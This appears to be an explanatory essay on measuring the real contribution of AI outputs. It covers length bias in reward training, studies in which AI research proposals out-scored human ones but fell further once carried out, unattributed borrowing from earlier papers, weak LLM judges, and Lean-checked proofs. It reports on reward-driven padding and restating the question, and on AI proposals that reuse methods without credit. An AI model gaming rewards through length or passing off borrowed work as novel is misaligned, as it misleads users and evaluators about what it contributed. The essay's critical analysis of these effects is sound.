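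FLIP's benchmark results suggest that it measures relevance more than contribution. When thirteen small models used it to pick the best of four responses, they succeeded 59.6% of the time when the test was staying on topic, but only 27.9% when it was factual accuracy, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with FLIP raised its average on five benchmarks from 62.3 to as much as 64.9, slightly more than training with LLM judges. Those benchmarks mostly check final answers and compliance with instructions, so they might not reveal a growing habit of restating the question. A simple safeguard would be to delete everything in a response that can be inferred from the prompt before asking a model to guess the prompt.

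### When length carries information

A reward model that scores longer answers higher may be partly right, because longer answers often contain more facts. The invented two-feature reward assumed that length and number of claims vary independently, in which case training would produce 3.8 claims in 325 words. If the two had a correlation of 0.5, training would produce 4.3 claims in 375 words. Rewarding length would then give the user more information, although each claim would still take about 87 words instead of the original 67.

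To test whether preference training adds information or padding, researchers could give the same prompts to a model just before and just after that training, then measure how much information each response contributes, in total and per 100 words. They should also ask the earlier model for answers as long as the later model's. If these longer answers contribute as much as the later model's, training has taught the model little beyond how long to write. Developers are best placed to run this test because they have both versions of the model.

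Mahmoud and colleagues' work on rubrics comes close to this comparison. They counted the claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. As answers satisfied more of the rubric items that ask for content, they contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01), so the number of true claims must have tended to rise too. The fall in rated correctness may therefore reflect more errors rather than a higher error rate, because the judges were told to base that rating on the number of errors. But more true claims don't necessarily mean more contribution, and the judges also rated the longer answers less relevant.

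Training that rewards facts directly can make answers much longer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model whose responses grew from about 100 tokens to 700, mainly because training rewarded it for covering more facts from a checklist.

Preference training can make responses shorter. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compares 12 preference-training methods on two starting models. For each model, ten of the 12 methods shortened responses, and all 12 raised the win rate against an older version of GPT-4. Direct preference optimisation, the best known of these methods, needs no separate reward model. It cut one model's average response from 1,254 tokens to 921 and raised its win rate from 10% to 39%. Token counts don't distinguish between removing padding and removing facts.

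## Research ideas judged before and after they were tried

A grader can check a fact against a source, but no source can confirm that a proposed experiment will work. A research proposal can read well and contain no false statements, yet produce no useful results when carried out. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had experts rate a set of proposals in one study, then paid other experts to carry some of them out in a second.

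In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Forty-nine wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; 24 did both. Every idea had to be a new way of prompting a language model, on one of seven topics such as coding, mathematics or social bias. Si and colleagues paired each human idea with an AI idea on the same topic, so neither side could gain by choosing more exciting topics.

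The AI ideas came from a system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, discarded all but about 200 as duplicates, and ranked those that remained. Si picked a second set of AI ideas by hand from the same pool.

All the proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, the same as guessing. But the AI proposals were still longer after the rewriting, averaging 1,186 words to the human ones' 902. Padding raises the scores experts give to peer reviews, so length could explain some of the AI ideas' advantage.

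| Average score, out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Both sets of AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas for novelty, whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. On overall quality, the AI ideas that the system ranked highest did not differ significantly from the human ideas, but the hand-picked ones scored significantly higher in two of the three tests.

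When the researchers used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The same measure gave 71.9% for papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference, whose reviewers could see results. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

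The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on.

### What happened when people tried them

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from them, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers about the results. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

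| Average score, out of 10 | Human: proposal | Human: finished project | Change | AI: proposal | AI: finished project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

These AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures when judged as proposals. They scored lower on all four as finished projects, but with only 43 projects, none of those differences was significant. The firmest result is that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure (*p* between 0.001 and 0.025). This analysis compares each idea with its own earlier score, which removes much of the variation in quality between ideas.

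If each review counts as a separate data point, the finished human projects score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, but not on novelty. That test overstates the evidence, because the four or five reviews of one project are not independent.

### What a proposal can hide

People who review a proposal have to imagine its results. One reviewer of an AI-generated idea for reducing bias said it would be worthy of any conference, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once the idea has been carried out, reviewers can judge the actual experiments and results.

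Some ideas had only a weak measured effect. One reviewer said that an AI idea called Empathetic Cascading Networks did not do markedly better than a basic prompt for empathy, and gave it a low overall score for this reason. If the basic prompt works about as well, the rest of the method is elaboration.

Reviewers of the finished projects also noticed missing baselines, the existing methods that a new one has to beat. One reviewer complained that an AI project had used only the simplest baselines, and another objected that a method needed too much computing. People who had read only the proposals almost entirely overlooked such problems.

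Other proposals included studies that nobody carried out. An AI idea called Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's outputs, which one reviewer thought could be "a major contribution". The researcher who carried out the idea used an LLM judge instead, to save time and money. A later reviewer complained that without human ratings it was hard to tell whether the outputs had really improved. Researchers replaced the planned human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and for none of the human ideas. A model can add an expensive study to a proposal by writing one more sentence, while a researcher who expects to run the study has a reason to leave it out.

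Execution also removes the model's prose, because the person who ran the experiments wrote the paper. Any points the AI ideas had gained from a fluent or lengthy proposal would have disappeared.

### How far to trust the drop

Changes during execution don't seem to explain the result. The researchers allowed changes to details such as datasets and metrics but not to the core method, and both groups averaged about three changes per idea. Excluding the six ideas whose human evaluation was dropped did not change the conclusions. Reviewers also rated the two groups about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. People spent longer on the human ideas (113 hours on average, compared with 94), which may have helped those projects a little.

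Luck in the first round of ratings probably explains more. As proposals, the AI ideas in the second study averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for the AI ideas in the first study. The human ideas in the second study averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all human ideas. If these differences were just noise, new reviewers rating the same proposals would have narrowed the gap between AI and human ideas by about 0.8 points. But the AI ideas lost 1.83 points more than the human ideas, so noise would leave about one point unexplained.

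The study covers only prompting techniques, and its AI ideas came from a 2024 model. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six current models in four research areas with papers that researchers published in 2026. In blinded expert review, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The comparison favors the human papers, because published ideas are usually the ones that worked, but it still suggests that newer models write a convincing proposal more easily than they find an idea likely to succeed.

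### Ideas that already existed

The AI ideas lost a point for novelty after they were tried, which is odd because running an experiment doesn't change what other people have published. Perhaps an old method is easier to recognise once someone has implemented it.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to search for their sources. Thirty-six were new proposals from Si and colleagues' system, four were proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten were papers by another system, The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that the document combined significant parts of two or three earlier works without credit.

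Eighteen of the 50 documents (36%) scored 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of the 50 documents). They could not reach some of the other authors. The confirmed cases include two of Si and colleagues' four examples. Only two of the 50 documents seemed completely original. The system's own check for overlap with published papers removes only about 1% of proposals.

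The experts did not search for the sources of any human proposals, so these figures don't show that models borrow more than people do. Experts who expect plagiarism may also be more inclined to see it, and the authors who confirmed the cases had some incentive to see their own work in them.

The overlap does change what a high novelty rating means. The reviewers in the 2024 study looked for earlier work, and 80 of their 298 reviews linked to an existing paper to explain why an idea was not novel. But they spent only about half an hour on each review. A high rating therefore means that two to four experts didn't recognise the idea in that time, and it might still not be new to the field.

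This may not matter to someone who asks an assistant for a method, because a published method that works is often more useful than an original one nobody has tried. But these proposals did not name their sources, so a reader could not look up whether the method had worked and might spend a hundred hours finding out what someone else had already reported.

### Can models recognise a good proposal?

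In the 2024 study, the best LLM judge agreed with the reviewers' average scores 53.3% of the time, close to guessing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) repeated this kind of test with much newer models, using AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher with strong confidence had scored one at least two points above the other.

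Scores from other researchers favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs. Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models, matched the label in 60%. If all 19 had been guessing, at least one would do that well about half the time. However, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more, which suggests that it had some skill.

Some errors came from giving the prompt too much weight. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question, and both people and models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' stated reasons still centred on the question 42% of the time. Removing the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs. Since it scored 60% overall, it must have been right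 on only about a quarter of the 18, far worse than guessing. FLIP, the reward that has a model guess the prompt from the response, has a similar weakness.

The human labels have limits too. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels record only which ones experts liked. In Si and colleagues' second study, experts' scores for a proposal mostly predicted the finished project's scores only weakly. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to real outcomes. It contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the soundness scores that reviewers had given the papers.

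### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can verify a result without relying on anyone's opinion of how it reads. People and models write formal proofs in the programming language Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Fluent commentary around the proof doesn't affect the outcome.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge spent a year on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024), a thread begun that year and continued since, they released Lean-verified proofs for related problems. Those proofs settle whether the results are true, which favourable reviews could not have done.

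Correctness is only one part of contribution, though. Lean would also accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, or a copy of a centuries-old proof. Whether Buckmaster and Alpöge's results are new depends on what other mathematicians had already proved. People must judge how important the results are, based partly on how much they help with the harder problem.

People also have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, because Lean can't. A mistake in a definition could turn a famous problem into an easy one, and Lean would still accept the proof. Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof. Lean also can't determine whether a proof explains why the result is true or whether its methods will help with other problems.

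Lean also can't show whose ideas a proof contains, even when it confirms every step. Anaguma also reports that Buckmaster said OpenAI researchers had told him about an internal model's proof of a major result on the same problem. Buckmaster was concerned that OpenAI might have trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained their drafts.
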